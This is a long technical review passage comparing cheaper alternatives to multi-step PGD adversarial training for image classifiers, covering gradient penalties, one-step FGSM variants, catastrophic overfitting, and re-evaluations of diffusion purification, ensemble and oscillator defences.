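The best evidence that a gradient penalty can replace the attack comes from Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They found that the gradient's average ℓ1 norm was about 3,900 for an ordinary ImageNet transformer and 37 for an adversarially trained one with the same architecture. They then asked how much of the robustness they could get by training a model to reduce the gradient directly.

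They used a Swin Transformer, a vision transformer that compares image patches within small windows. They started from an ordinarily trained network and continued for 100 epochs with the loss

0.8 · L(x) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁

The budget ε was 4/255, and σ = 0.225 converts it to the rescaled pixel values that the network receives. The second term is therefore 1.2 times the first-order estimate of how much an ℓ∞ attack would increase the loss. This term was computed exactly, with double backpropagation, and only on natural images. The comparison network was trained with the best ImageNet recipe published at the time, which used three PGD steps per update.

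| Training method (ImageNet, Swin Transformer) | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| 3-step PGD training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

Training with the penalty reached 92% of the baseline's robust accuracy using 63% of the computation, and clean accuracy was slightly higher. The small gaps at 1/255 and 2/255 may understate the advantage of PGD training, since PGD training aimed at those budgets might have done better. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also ran 100-step PGD at budgets up to 32/255. The gap widened with the budget but stayed below 10 points, and both networks' accuracy fell smoothly towards zero.

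A heavier penalty raised accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. The remaining gap seems to arise away from the natural image. At the natural image, the two networks had almost the same average gradient and curvature, but along the path of an attack, both rose faster in the network trained with the penalty. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues fine-tuned the adversarially trained network for one epoch with the penalty applied to PGD examples, it reached 56.49%, slightly above the baseline, but this required the inner search again.

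On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with the gradient penalty had 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 42.05% for the PGD-trained baseline. Its clean accuracy was much higher, at 77.74% compared with 69.81%. However, the baseline was weak, since Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network has about 87% clean accuracy and 44% accuracy under AutoAttack.

The gradient's pattern also matters. In robust networks, the gradient is largest along the edges of objects. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to align its gradients with image edges, without directly penalising their size, and it kept 35.02% accuracy on ImageNet under attacks of size 4/255.

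### Smooth activation functions

Earlier gradient penalties had performed poorly on ImageNet, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced much of the problem to ReLU units, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 as the input passes zero. GELU, which Swin Transformers use, and SiLU are similar functions without the sharp corner. To isolate the effect of the activation function, they replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50, briefly fine-tuned each version to recover its accuracy, and then trained it with each method.

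| Activation function (ImageNet, ResNet-50) | Gradient penalty: clean | Gradient penalty: AutoAttack | PGD training: clean | PGD training: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with smooth activations raised robust accuracy by one or two points under PGD training and by more than 23 points under the gradient penalty. Minimizing the penalty requires computing how the slope changes as the weights change. In a ReLU network, much of that change happens in jumps when units switch on or off. Backpropagation does not account for these jumps, so gradient descent cannot reliably reduce the penalty.

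Gradient penalties can still work with ReLU units. Finlay and Oberman's ReLU networks gained some robustness, perhaps because their shortcut compares the loss at two points and can detect a jump between them. Smooth activations are also easy to adopt, and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes them as the norm in modern architectures.

### Telling a flat loss from a hidden gradient

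A small loss gradient does not by itself show that a network is robust, because rescaling the network's scores can shrink the gradient without moving any decision boundary. For example, doubling the scores of a two-class network with a margin of 5 makes the loss gradient more than 70 times smaller.

Finlay and Oberman derived a condition that such rescaling cannot satisfy. Let m be the margin, the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score. Let ω be the most that any change within the budget can lower the margin beyond what the gradient predicts. No such change can cause an error if

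m ≥ ε‖∇ₓm‖ + ω

To be robust, a network needs a large margin, a small gradient and a small ω, where the gradient is again measured in the norm that matches the attack. Doubling the scores doubles all three, so it doesn't make the network more robust. Soft quantisation makes the gradient almost zero, but its steps keep ω large.

For a large network, ω can only be estimated from samples, so the condition does not certify its robustness. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the estimates implied an error rate of at most 55.3% for the network with the stronger penalty, but attacks caused errors on 58.7% of images.

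One can still test whether the gradient predicts the loss nearby. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured how far the loss deviated from a straight line between random points within 4/255 of an image. Compared with ordinary training, the average squared deviation was about 190 times smaller with the gradient penalty and about 430 times smaller with PGD training.

They also looked for the usual signs of gradient masking. Doubling the iterations of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points. Adversarial examples transferred from the PGD-trained network left 63.59% accuracy, while a direct PGD attack left 54%. The direct attack should be the stronger one if gradients aren't masked. These are the designers' own tests, and a specially designed attack might lower accuracy further. But the penalty is used only during training, so the finished network has no extra layer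 or randomness for an attacker to work around.

### Penalties without input gradients

In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) removed gradients with respect to the image from training altogether. In a ReLU network, they take the difference between each layer's values before and after the ReLUs and pass it through the remaining layers with their ReLUs removed. The results indicate how the network's scores tend to shift when the image changes in sensitive directions, and training penalises shifts that would change the predicted label. This requires extra forward passes but no search for adversarial images.

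On MNIST, the penalty took about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. The network trained with it matched 40-step PGD training when the ℓ2 change was at most 1.2% of the image's ℓ2 norm, and 3-step training up to 2%. Above those limits, it fell behind. Both limits are very small, since an ordinary network still had 88.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at 7.5%. Johnson and Rim do not claim that the method works on larger images.

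In *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026), a different derivative penalty raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under 10-step PGD at 8/255 by only about one percentage point over a network with a standard final classifier.

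## Must the attack used in training take many steps?

Training can use a single-step attack when the perturbation budget is small, but ten-step PGD still gives more robustness at the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and the gap widens at larger budgets. One FGSM step roughly doubles the computation of ordinary training, while seven PGD steps multiply it by up to eight. Until 2019, however, most researchers believed that a network trained on one-step attacks would resist only one-step attacks.

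### Free adversarial training

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, started from the fact that ordinary training already does most of the work of an attack. The backward pass computes how the loss responds to the weights, layer by layer, from the output back to the input. Continuing it to the pixels takes little extra work and yields the gradient that an attacker needs. Their method uses both gradients:

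1. Add the current change δ to a batch of images, and run one forward and one backward pass.
2. Update the weights with the weight gradient. Move every pixel of δ by ε along the sign of the pixel gradient, and clip δ to the budget.
3. Repeat this m times on the same batch, then go on to the next batch, starting from the δ left over from the last one.

Training makes 1/m as many passes through the dataset, so total computation stays about the same as for ordinary training. Each attack step uses a gradient computed just before the latest weight update, so the method relies on each update changing the network only slightly.

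With m = 8 on CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet kept 46.33% accuracy under 20-step PGD with ten restarts, compared with 45.53% for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Training took 785 minutes, compared with 5,418 for the PGD-trained network and 780 for ordinary training. Shafahi and colleagues report an overall speed-up of 3 to 30 times, depending on how many attack steps the older method used.

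"Adversarial Training for Free!" reports training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet in about two days on four P100 graphics cards. With perturbations limited to 2/255, half the usual limit, the network's accuracy under PGD was 36% when each minibatch was replayed twice (m = 2) and 40% to 43% with m between 4 and 8. At 4/255, the free method reached 31.8%, while two-step PGD training reached 36.3% but took about 3.5 times as long.

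Two days on four cards is about eight days on one, far less than the 1,500 days that Zheng and colleagues had estimated for PGD training on ImageNet. Most of the difference is because their estimate assumed an unusually long training run. The two-step PGD run took the equivalent of 29 days on one card. Ten steps need about 3.7 times as many passes through the network, so a ten-step run would take around 106 days. Full PGD training on ImageNet was therefore slow in 2018, but it would probably have taken less than a tenth of the time Zheng and colleagues estimated.

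### FGSM from a random starting point

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that free training worked mainly because each attack began from a leftover change instead of from the clean image. They replaced the leftover change with random noise and took one FGSM step from there:

δ = clip( η + α · sign(∇ₓL(x + η)) )

Here η is drawn uniformly from −ε to ε for each pixel, α is the step size, and clip brings the result back within the budget. The trained networks were tested against 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

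| Training method (CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 8/255) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| Free training, m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 21 |
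| 7-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

In Wong and colleagues' table, PGD training is more than four points ahead of one-step training, although they describe one-step training as equally effective. Free training trails PGD training by a similar margin in that table, although it had earlier matched the network of Mądry and colleagues. That older network trained for much longer without early stopping, so robust overfitting had probably weakened it.

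Most of the speed-up that Wong and colleagues reported came from changes other than using fewer attack steps. Their method reached 45% robust accuracy in six minutes, while the original PGD recipe took over 80 hours on the same hardware. But PGD training reached 45% in 17 minutes once they gave it the same smaller network, lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, so using fewer steps made training less than three times faster.

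"Fast Is Better Than Free" (Wong et al., 2020) reports that one-step adversarial training on ImageNet matched free training at a perturbation size of 2/255, with 43.4% accuracy under PGD, and took 12 hours instead of 52. At 4/255, its accuracy under PGD was 30.2%, about a point lower than free training's.

An experiment on MNIST showed that one-step training can produce real robustness. Wong and colleagues trained two small networks, one with FGSM and one with 40-step PGD, and used an exact solver to check every permitted change at a budget of 0.1. The solver proved 96.8% accuracy for the FGSM network and 96.7% for the PGD network. Gradient masking cannot inflate these figures, because the solver does not follow gradients.

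### Catastrophic overfitting

The zeros in the table come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. A network gains robustness for many epochs and then loses all of it within one or two. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one such collapse in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

1. For about 22 epochs, the loss is nearly linear within the budget. FGSM finds changes almost as harmful as those PGD finds, and the PGD loss is never more than 5% higher.
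2. Around epoch 23, the loss surface bends. The gradient at a clean image and the gradient at a random point nearby had pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.95. The cosine drops to 0.05, which means that the two directions are almost perpendicular.
3. The FGSM step now leads to harmless images. Accuracy under FGSM jumps from 43.5% to 86.7%.
4. PGD, which recomputes the gradient as it goes, still finds harmful changes. Accuracy under PGD falls from 40.1% to 0%.

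Training cannot correct the fault because it uses only the FGSM images, on which the network now does very well.

A one-dimensional example shows how both attacks can start from the same gradient and get opposite results. Let s be the share of the budget used along the FGSM direction, and suppose the loss is

L(s) = 0.1 + 12s(1 − s)

The slope at s = 0 is 12, so FGSM takes the full step to s = 1, where the loss is 0.1 again. PGD with steps of a quarter of the budget climbs to s = 0.5 and stops there because the slope is zero. The loss there is 3.1, and the network gives the right class a probability below 5%. Real networks behave similarly. When Wong and colleagues attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the harmful pixel changes tended to lie between zero and the limit, whereas for a robust network they were mostly at the limit.

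Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced the collapse even in a shallow network, with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies small pixel noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine between gradients from 0.08 to 0.71. The researchers could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

Researchers have since proposed other accounts of how the collapse begins. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points to training images whose loss falls after the attack step instead of rising. A few such images appear before the collapse, and a penalty that limits them prevented it in the tests. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network almost completely loses the features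 that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger pattern. These accounts may describe different aspects of the same change.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD on a single training batch after each epoch and ended training when accuracy under this attack suddenly dropped. This made FGSM training usable even when the attack started from the clean image, but the network reached only 71.14% clean accuracy and 38.86% accuracy under PGD because training had to end before it was complete.

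### Why a random start helps, and where it fails

Wong and colleagues thought that random starts helped by varying the training examples. FGSM from a clean image always moves each pixel by the full ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running ten-step PGD training with every pixel change increased to the full ε. The network was as robust as with normal PGD training (50.6% against 50.5%), so smaller changes are not essential.

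They proposed that a random start helps because it shortens the change. Some pixels start on one side and step back towards the middle, so the total change has about the same ℓ2 length as moving every pixel by 7/255 instead of 8/255. The linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. When they stopped both early, FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.35%, close to the 45.60% with a random start.

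A small reduction in length helps only when the budget is small enough. With a random start, training on CIFAR-10 worked up to a budget of 9/255 but collapsed to 0% at 10/255. At 16/255, free training collapsed, as did some runs of two-step PGD training.

### Gradient alignment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, keeps the loss straight enough for FGSM to work. It adds a penalty to FGSM training:

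λ · ( 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) ) )

Here η is again random noise within the budget, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero if the two gradients point the same way and equals λ if they are perpendicular.

Unlike a gradient penalty, GradAlign depends only on the gradient's direction, not its size, so networks trained with GradAlign but without FGSM gained little robustness. At 16/255, FGSM with GradAlign reached 28.88% accuracy under PGD, compared with 25.38% for FGSM with the curvature penalty from CURE. FGSM with an ordinary ℓ2 gradient penalty averaged 13.64% and varied widely between runs.

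GradAlign requires double backpropagation, so training takes about three times as long as with FGSM alone. This removes much of the time saved over PGD, and two-step PGD was slightly more robust at 8/255.

### Stronger noise without clipping

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, prevented the collapse without the extra computation. Their method, N-FGSM, draws noise from twice the usual range, takes a full FGSM step from the noisy image and leaves out the clipping:

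x′ = x + η + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x + η)), with η between −2ε and 2ε

Clipping can cancel much of the FGSM step, which every pixel would otherwise receive in full. Suppose the budget is 8 grey levels, the noise has moved a pixel up by 6, and the FGSM step adds 10. Clipping returns the pixel to 8 above its original value, so the step has moved it by only 2. The stronger the noise, the more often this happens, and the more the training image resembles one with random noise alone.

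N-FGSM's perturbations are about one and a half times as long as plain FGSM's, so shorter perturbations cannot be the general reason why noise prevents the collapse. de Jorge and colleagues found that the loss surface of their networks stayed smooth, much as it does with GradAlign. This fits the theory that training on small noise penalises the curvature of the loss but not its slope. In N-FGSM, the attack step penalises the slope, and the noise keeps the loss close enough to linear for the step to work.

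Their other tests also support the view that the noise and the FGSM step serve different purposes. Training with larger FGSM steps and no noise always ended at 0% accuracy under PGD. With noise of up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68%, but a step of 1.5ε caused a collapse, so a larger step needs stronger noise. Noise alone gave no significant robustness against larger attacks.

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, reached a similar method by simplifying GradAlign. They first aligned the network's output scores instead of its gradients, which halved the training time. They then found that they could drop the alignment and keep only the noise on the image. *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020) had earlier combined uniform noise before the FGSM step with a layer that injects noise of learned strength.

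N-FGSM still needs some tuning. A Wide ResNet at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 needed noise of up to 4ε, and some networks trained on photographs of house numbers needed stronger noise or a smaller step. Longer training caused ordinary robust overfitting but not a collapse, and accuracy under PGD fell from 48.48% at its best to 36.56% at the end.

### One step against ten

AutoAttack confirms that N-FGSM and GradAlign produce real robustness. De Jorge and colleagues trained and tested a separate ResNet-18 at each budget.

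| Training method (CIFAR-10, AutoAttack) | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65.99% | 54.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 65.65% | 53.99% | 44.11% | 28.66% | 18.4% |
| N-FGSM | 66.06% | 53.94% | 44.36% | 30.45% | 19.0% |

For perturbations up to 6/255, plain FGSM does as well as either remedy. At 8/255, N-FGSM slightly exceeds the 44.04% accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network under AutoAttack, even though that network was much wider. One-step training can therefore match the PGD result that set the standard in 2018.

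One-step methods produce less robust classifiers than PGD training on the same network. Neither group ran AutoAttack on its PGD-trained networks, so the best direct comparison comes from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who trained each network five times and tested it against 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

| Training method (CIFAR-10, ResNet-18) | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from a random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
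| Free training, m = 8 | 45.90% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| 2-step PGD | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| 2-step PGD with GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% |
| 10-step PGD | 50.04% | 33.24% |

Ten-step PGD's lead over GradAlign grows from 2.5 points to 4.4 as the perturbation budget doubles. De Jorge and colleagues also found that the gap between PGD and N-FGSM widens with the budget. At 16/255, AutoAttack lowers the GradAlign network's accuracy by a further eight points, to 20.56%, so PGD's lead over GradAlign could be different under AutoAttack.

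On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at the usual budget of 4/255 in either group's tests. At 6/255, the groups got opposite results. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 20.6% accuracy with plain FGSM and 0.1% with a random start, while de Jorge and colleagues measured 0.08% with plain FGSM and 16.49% with a random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat their ImageNet runs, so chance may have decided which network collapsed.

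Researchers are still working on the problem in 2026. *SORA* (2026) lists remedies that adapt the step size during training or start each attack from a change saved earlier. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) is a framework for comparing fast methods on equal terms. Free training is also still used, for instance in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

Bartoldson and colleagues and Wu and colleagues trained the strongest CIFAR-10 networks, both with ten-step TRADES. For ImageNet, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues chose a recipe with only three PGD steps as the best published one. The CIFAR-10 networks lead N-FGSM by about 30 points under AutoAttack. Most of this lead comes from their size and their millions of synthetic training images, since training the same ResNet-18 with ten steps instead of one gained only a few points.

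One-step training might do better in a comparison that gave both methods equal computation. As Bartoldson and colleagues count it, a training step with one attack step takes as much computation as five forward passes, and a training step with ten PGD steps takes as much as 23. Training N-FGSM for longer raised its best accuracy by less than half a point, so the saved computation would have to go into a larger network or more images.

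## Can architecture or processing at test time replace adversarial training?

Architecture and test-time processing have not yet replaced adversarial training on CIFAR-10, although several defences of this kind were first reported to have robust accuracies above 70%. None of them computes attacks during training, so any of them would make PGD training unnecessary if its reported accuracy were correct. Other researchers re-tested diffusion purification and a multi-resolution ensemble and found much lower accuracies. A 2026 paper reports 76.63% for an oscillator network, but apparently no outside group has tested it yet.

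### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposes DiffPure, a defence that cleans each image instead of changing the classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to the image, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise in many small steps, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier.

The noise is meant to mask the attack. Stronger noise makes noisy copies of a clean image and its attacked version harder to tell apart, so the denoiser should turn both into similar pictures. With a standard noise schedule, 100 of the 1,000 possible noising steps add noise of about 43 grey levels to each pixel, while the attacker can change it by at most 8. But too much noise also erases the object in the picture.

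Carlini and colleagues used the same kind of denoiser in randomised smoothing. DiffPure does not take a vote over noisy copies of the image, so the proof for randomised smoothing does not apply to it, but its measured accuracy looked far higher than any certified accuracy. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) quote an accuracy of 71.29% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under the "rand" version of AutoAttack.

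A white-box attack on DiffPure needs the gradient through the whole denoising process. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate values of every pass through the network, so a long chain of passes needs more memory than a graphics card has. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a differential equation and solves a second equation to recover the gradient. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

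Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found a simpler way to attack these defences. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in a few large steps, so they backpropagated through this shortened process and tested the resulting images on the full defence. Their PGD attack took 200 steps and averaged over 20 random draws at each step. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 74.38% with adjoint gradients and to 46.84% with gradients from the shortened process.

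They tested several other defences, and a purifier of their own that cleans each image eight times, gently at first.

| Defence (CIFAR-10, 8/255) | Weaker attack | Accuracy left | Accuracy left with direct gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint gradients | 74.38% | 46.84% |
| GDMP (guided diffusion) | BPDA | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP (an earlier purifier) | BPDA | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO (predicts clean pixel colours) | BPDA | 47.18% | 0.00% |
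| SODEF (pulls features towards stable points) | Adjoint gradients | 57.76% | 49.28% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | BPDA | 88.40% | 55.82% |

BPDA had broken many earlier defences, but it was far too weak here, probably because it ignores how the attacker's changes affect the denoiser's output. AutoAttack was also weaker than PGD with averaging and left DiffPure with 63.60% accuracy.

SODEF was worse than useless in this test. The classifier it was protecting had 53.69% robust accuracy without it.

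GDMP has a different fault. To preserve the object, it steers the denoiser to keep the cleaned picture similar to the input, but the input also contains the attack. Without this guidance the defence kept 38.44%, and with a different measure of similarity it kept only 6.88%.

### Purification against adversarial training

Lee and Kim also ran PGD on adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, the best one with the same Wide ResNet architecture kept 66.01% accuracy under attack, about ten points more than their purifier. The gap was similar for larger networks.

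Combining adversarial training with a denoiser did not help either. One adversarially trained network's robust accuracy fell from 69.03% on its own to 58.24% with 100 noising steps and 52.97% with 200. The denoiser apparently added more vulnerability than it removed.

Purification looked better on ImageNet. Under attack at 4/255, Lee and Kim's purifier with an ordinary ResNet-50 had 42.15% accuracy, compared with 39.11% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 they tested. Its clean accuracy was also seven points higher. However, their ImageNet attack on the purifier took only 20 steps instead of 200, so its true accuracy under attack could be much lower.

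*DiffAttack* (2023) also reports successful attacks on diffusion purification. It attributes the failure of earlier attacks to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory limits and randomness.

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), Croce, Gowal and colleagues had already shown how much a robustness figure for such a defence depends on finding the worst change for that defence. Lee and Kim, who say their recommendations generally follow that work, advise testers to backpropagate through the whole defence where memory allows, to use the shortened process where it doesn't, and to prefer PGD with averaging to AutoAttack.

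Purification also moves computation from training to test time. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that purifying an image takes too long for real-time tasks, since the time grows with the number of diffusion steps. PGD training takes a lot of computation, but only once, and the finished network classifies an image as fast as one trained without it.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

The defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) avoids that delay by using a single pass through one network. The network receives several copies of the image at different resolutions, each with random noise and small random changes to colour and contrast. Linear classifiers then make predictions from several of the network's layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines these predictions.

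CrossMax is designed to stop any one layer from dominating. It works on a table with one row of class scores per layer:

1. Subtract each row's highest score from the whole row, so that every layer's favourite class gets 0.
2. Subtract each column's highest score from the whole column, so that every class has a best score of 0.
3. For each class, output its k-th highest score across the layers. The released code uses k = 3.

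Suppose three layers score "cat" and "dog" as (5, 3), (4, 1) and (0, 20), and an attacker controls the last layer. The average scores are 3 and 8, so averaging gives "dog". The first step changes the rows to (0, −2), (0, −3) and (−20, 0), and the second step changes nothing. With k = 2, "cat" gets 0 and "dog" gets −2, so the result is "cat", which matches the two layers the attacker doesn't control.

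Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 without adversarial training, and said that adding it raised these results to a new state of the art. They also showed that when an attack started from a blank image and pushed the network towards "cat", the resulting image had cat-like features, which suggested that the network's gradients were meaningful.

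In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its released code and no adversarial training. They attacked 100 test images from each dataset, strengthened the attack in stages, and repeated every test ten times to account for randomness.

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
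| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

After plain PGD, leaving CrossMax out of the attack caused the largest further drop in accuracy on both datasets. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that version, and tested the resulting images on the real defence. These images fooled it more often than images made by attacking it directly, which shows that CrossMax was masking gradients. CrossMax makes each class's output depend on only a few entries in the table, and a small change to the image can switch which entries those are.

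Two existing checks would have exposed the problem before publication. One is to plot the loss around an image, which in this case showed spikes that mostly disappeared when Zhang and colleagues fixed the random numbers. The other tests the attack by retraining the network's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then checking whether the attack finds it. The attack from the original evaluation found it only 60% of the time.

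The cat-like images were little evidence of robustness. Robust networks often have gradients that people can interpret, but the ensemble and ME-Net, an earlier defence, had them too, and both proved weak.

An earlier version of the re-evaluation, by four of the seven researchers, had a bug. It chained several attack stages together and measured each stage's budget from the previous stage's output, so the final changes were up to ten times larger than the limit. Fort found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected attack. Zhang and colleagues now save the adversarial images and check them with a separate program.

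Nobody could test the adversarially trained versions in the same way, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released those models or their training code. Those versions may well be more robust, but if so, adversarial training is a likely reason.

### Networks of coupled oscillators

Habibi and colleagues build their defence, oscillatory predictive learning (OPL), on AKOrN units, a kind of artificial neuron that Miyato, Löwe and colleagues introduced in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024). Each AKOrN unit holds a vector of length 1 in N dimensions, rather than the single number an ordinary unit holds. For N = 2, the vector behaves like the hand of a clock.

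The arrows turn in small steps. In the two-dimensional model behind the method, which the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto devised to describe synchronisation, the angle θᵢ of arrow i changes at the rate

ωᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ · sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here ωᵢ is the arrow's own speed of rotation, and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of its coupling to arrow j. A positive coupling pulls the two arrows into line, and a negative one pushes them apart. With a coupling of 1, an arrow 90 degrees away pulls with a strength of 1, and one 10 degrees away pulls with a strength of 0.17. In AKOrN, the image adds another pull on each arrow, and training sets the couplings.

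After a few steps, the network adds up groups of arrows with learned weights and passes on the lengths of the sums. For example, two arrows of length 1, each with a weight of 1, give 2 if they point the same way and 0 if they point in opposite directions. Turning all the arrows together doesn't change the lengths of the sums, so the information lies in the arrows' relative directions. The hope is that if an attack disturbs a few arrows, their neighbours will pull them back.

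Miyato and colleagues trained such a network on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples. Its accuracy was 88.91% on clean images and 58.91% under AutoAttack with averaging over random draws. A network with the same overall structure but ordinary repeated convolutions had 0% accuracy under attack. The best ordinary network they trained with Gaussian noise had 25.5%.

The result depends heavily on details of the design. In a version with attention layers, accuracy under attack fell from 51.56% to 0% when the arrows had four dimensions instead of two. Another test removed the projection, which discards the part of each pull that would stretch the arrow rather than turn it. Robust accuracy fell from 64.9% to 0.1%, even though the network rescales every arrow to length 1 afterwards.

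### What predictive pretraining adds

OPL adds a stage of training without labels before ordinary training with labels. Each stage lasts 400 epochs, and neither uses adversarial examples. In the first stage, the network learns to predict its internal representation of one randomly altered version of an image from another altered version of the same image. A slowly changing average of the network's weights keeps this stage stable.

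At test time, the arrows start in random directions, so Habibi and colleagues used the "rand" version of AutoAttack with 20 draws per step.

| Network (CIFAR-10, 8/255) | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack-rand accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.17% | 0.31% |
| ResNet-50 with the pretraining | 82.04% | 0.17% |
| Oscillators, N = 2, no pretraining | 84.99% | 64.98% |
| OPL, N = 2 | 86.81% | 76.63% |
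| OPL, N = 4 | 92.06% | 0.03% |

The pretraining does not improve a ResNet-50's accuracy but raises the oscillator network's by almost 12 points. Training took about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. Bartoldson and colleagues used 358 times as many to train their network that reached 73.71% accuracy. If the two accuracies were comparable, adversarial training would be a poor choice on CIFAR-10.

The figures are not comparable, because AutoAttack-rand runs only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, both gradient-based. For other defences, Habibi and colleagues quote robust accuracies under AutoAttack of 71.29% for DiffPure and 70.47% for Lee and Kim's purifier. Lee and Kim had already found lower accuracies with PGD, about 50% for DiffPure and 56% for their own purifier.

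### Signs for and against masking

The strongest evidence against the 76.63% accuracy comes from Habibi and colleagues' own transfer test. They used PGD to make adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 and tested OPL on them, and its accuracy fell to 70.59%. These examples were made without access to the oscillators, yet they lowered accuracy six points more than AutoAttack-rand, which had full access. Transferred examples were also more effective for ℓ2 attacks at a budget of 0.5, where OPL's accuracy was 78.52%, compared with 82.11% under direct PGD.

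This ordering is one of the standard signs of gradient masking. Whatever its cause, OPL's true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 can be at most 70.59%, because an adversarial example counts as an error no matter which attack produced it. Habibi and colleagues accept that AutoAttack-rand does not give the worst case and that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the figure.

Some of their other checks look better. Accuracy was 81.81% under the black-box Square Attack, which was weaker than the white-box attacks, as expected. But Lee and Kim's purifier had also passed this check, with 89.38% accuracy under Square Attack, before PGD cut its accuracy to 55.82%. Ordinary PGD on OPL with five draws per step left 79.80% accuracy after 10 steps and 76.10% after 100. That decline means the gradients carry some information, though Zhang and colleagues needed up to 400 steps and 100 draws to break the multi-resolution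 ensemble.

OPL also performs well on images with random noise and common corruptions. Ford and colleagues found that several defences relying on masked gradients did not improve performance on such images, so the oscillators probably make the network more stable. But networks trained on noise also handle it well, and attacks still defeat most of them.

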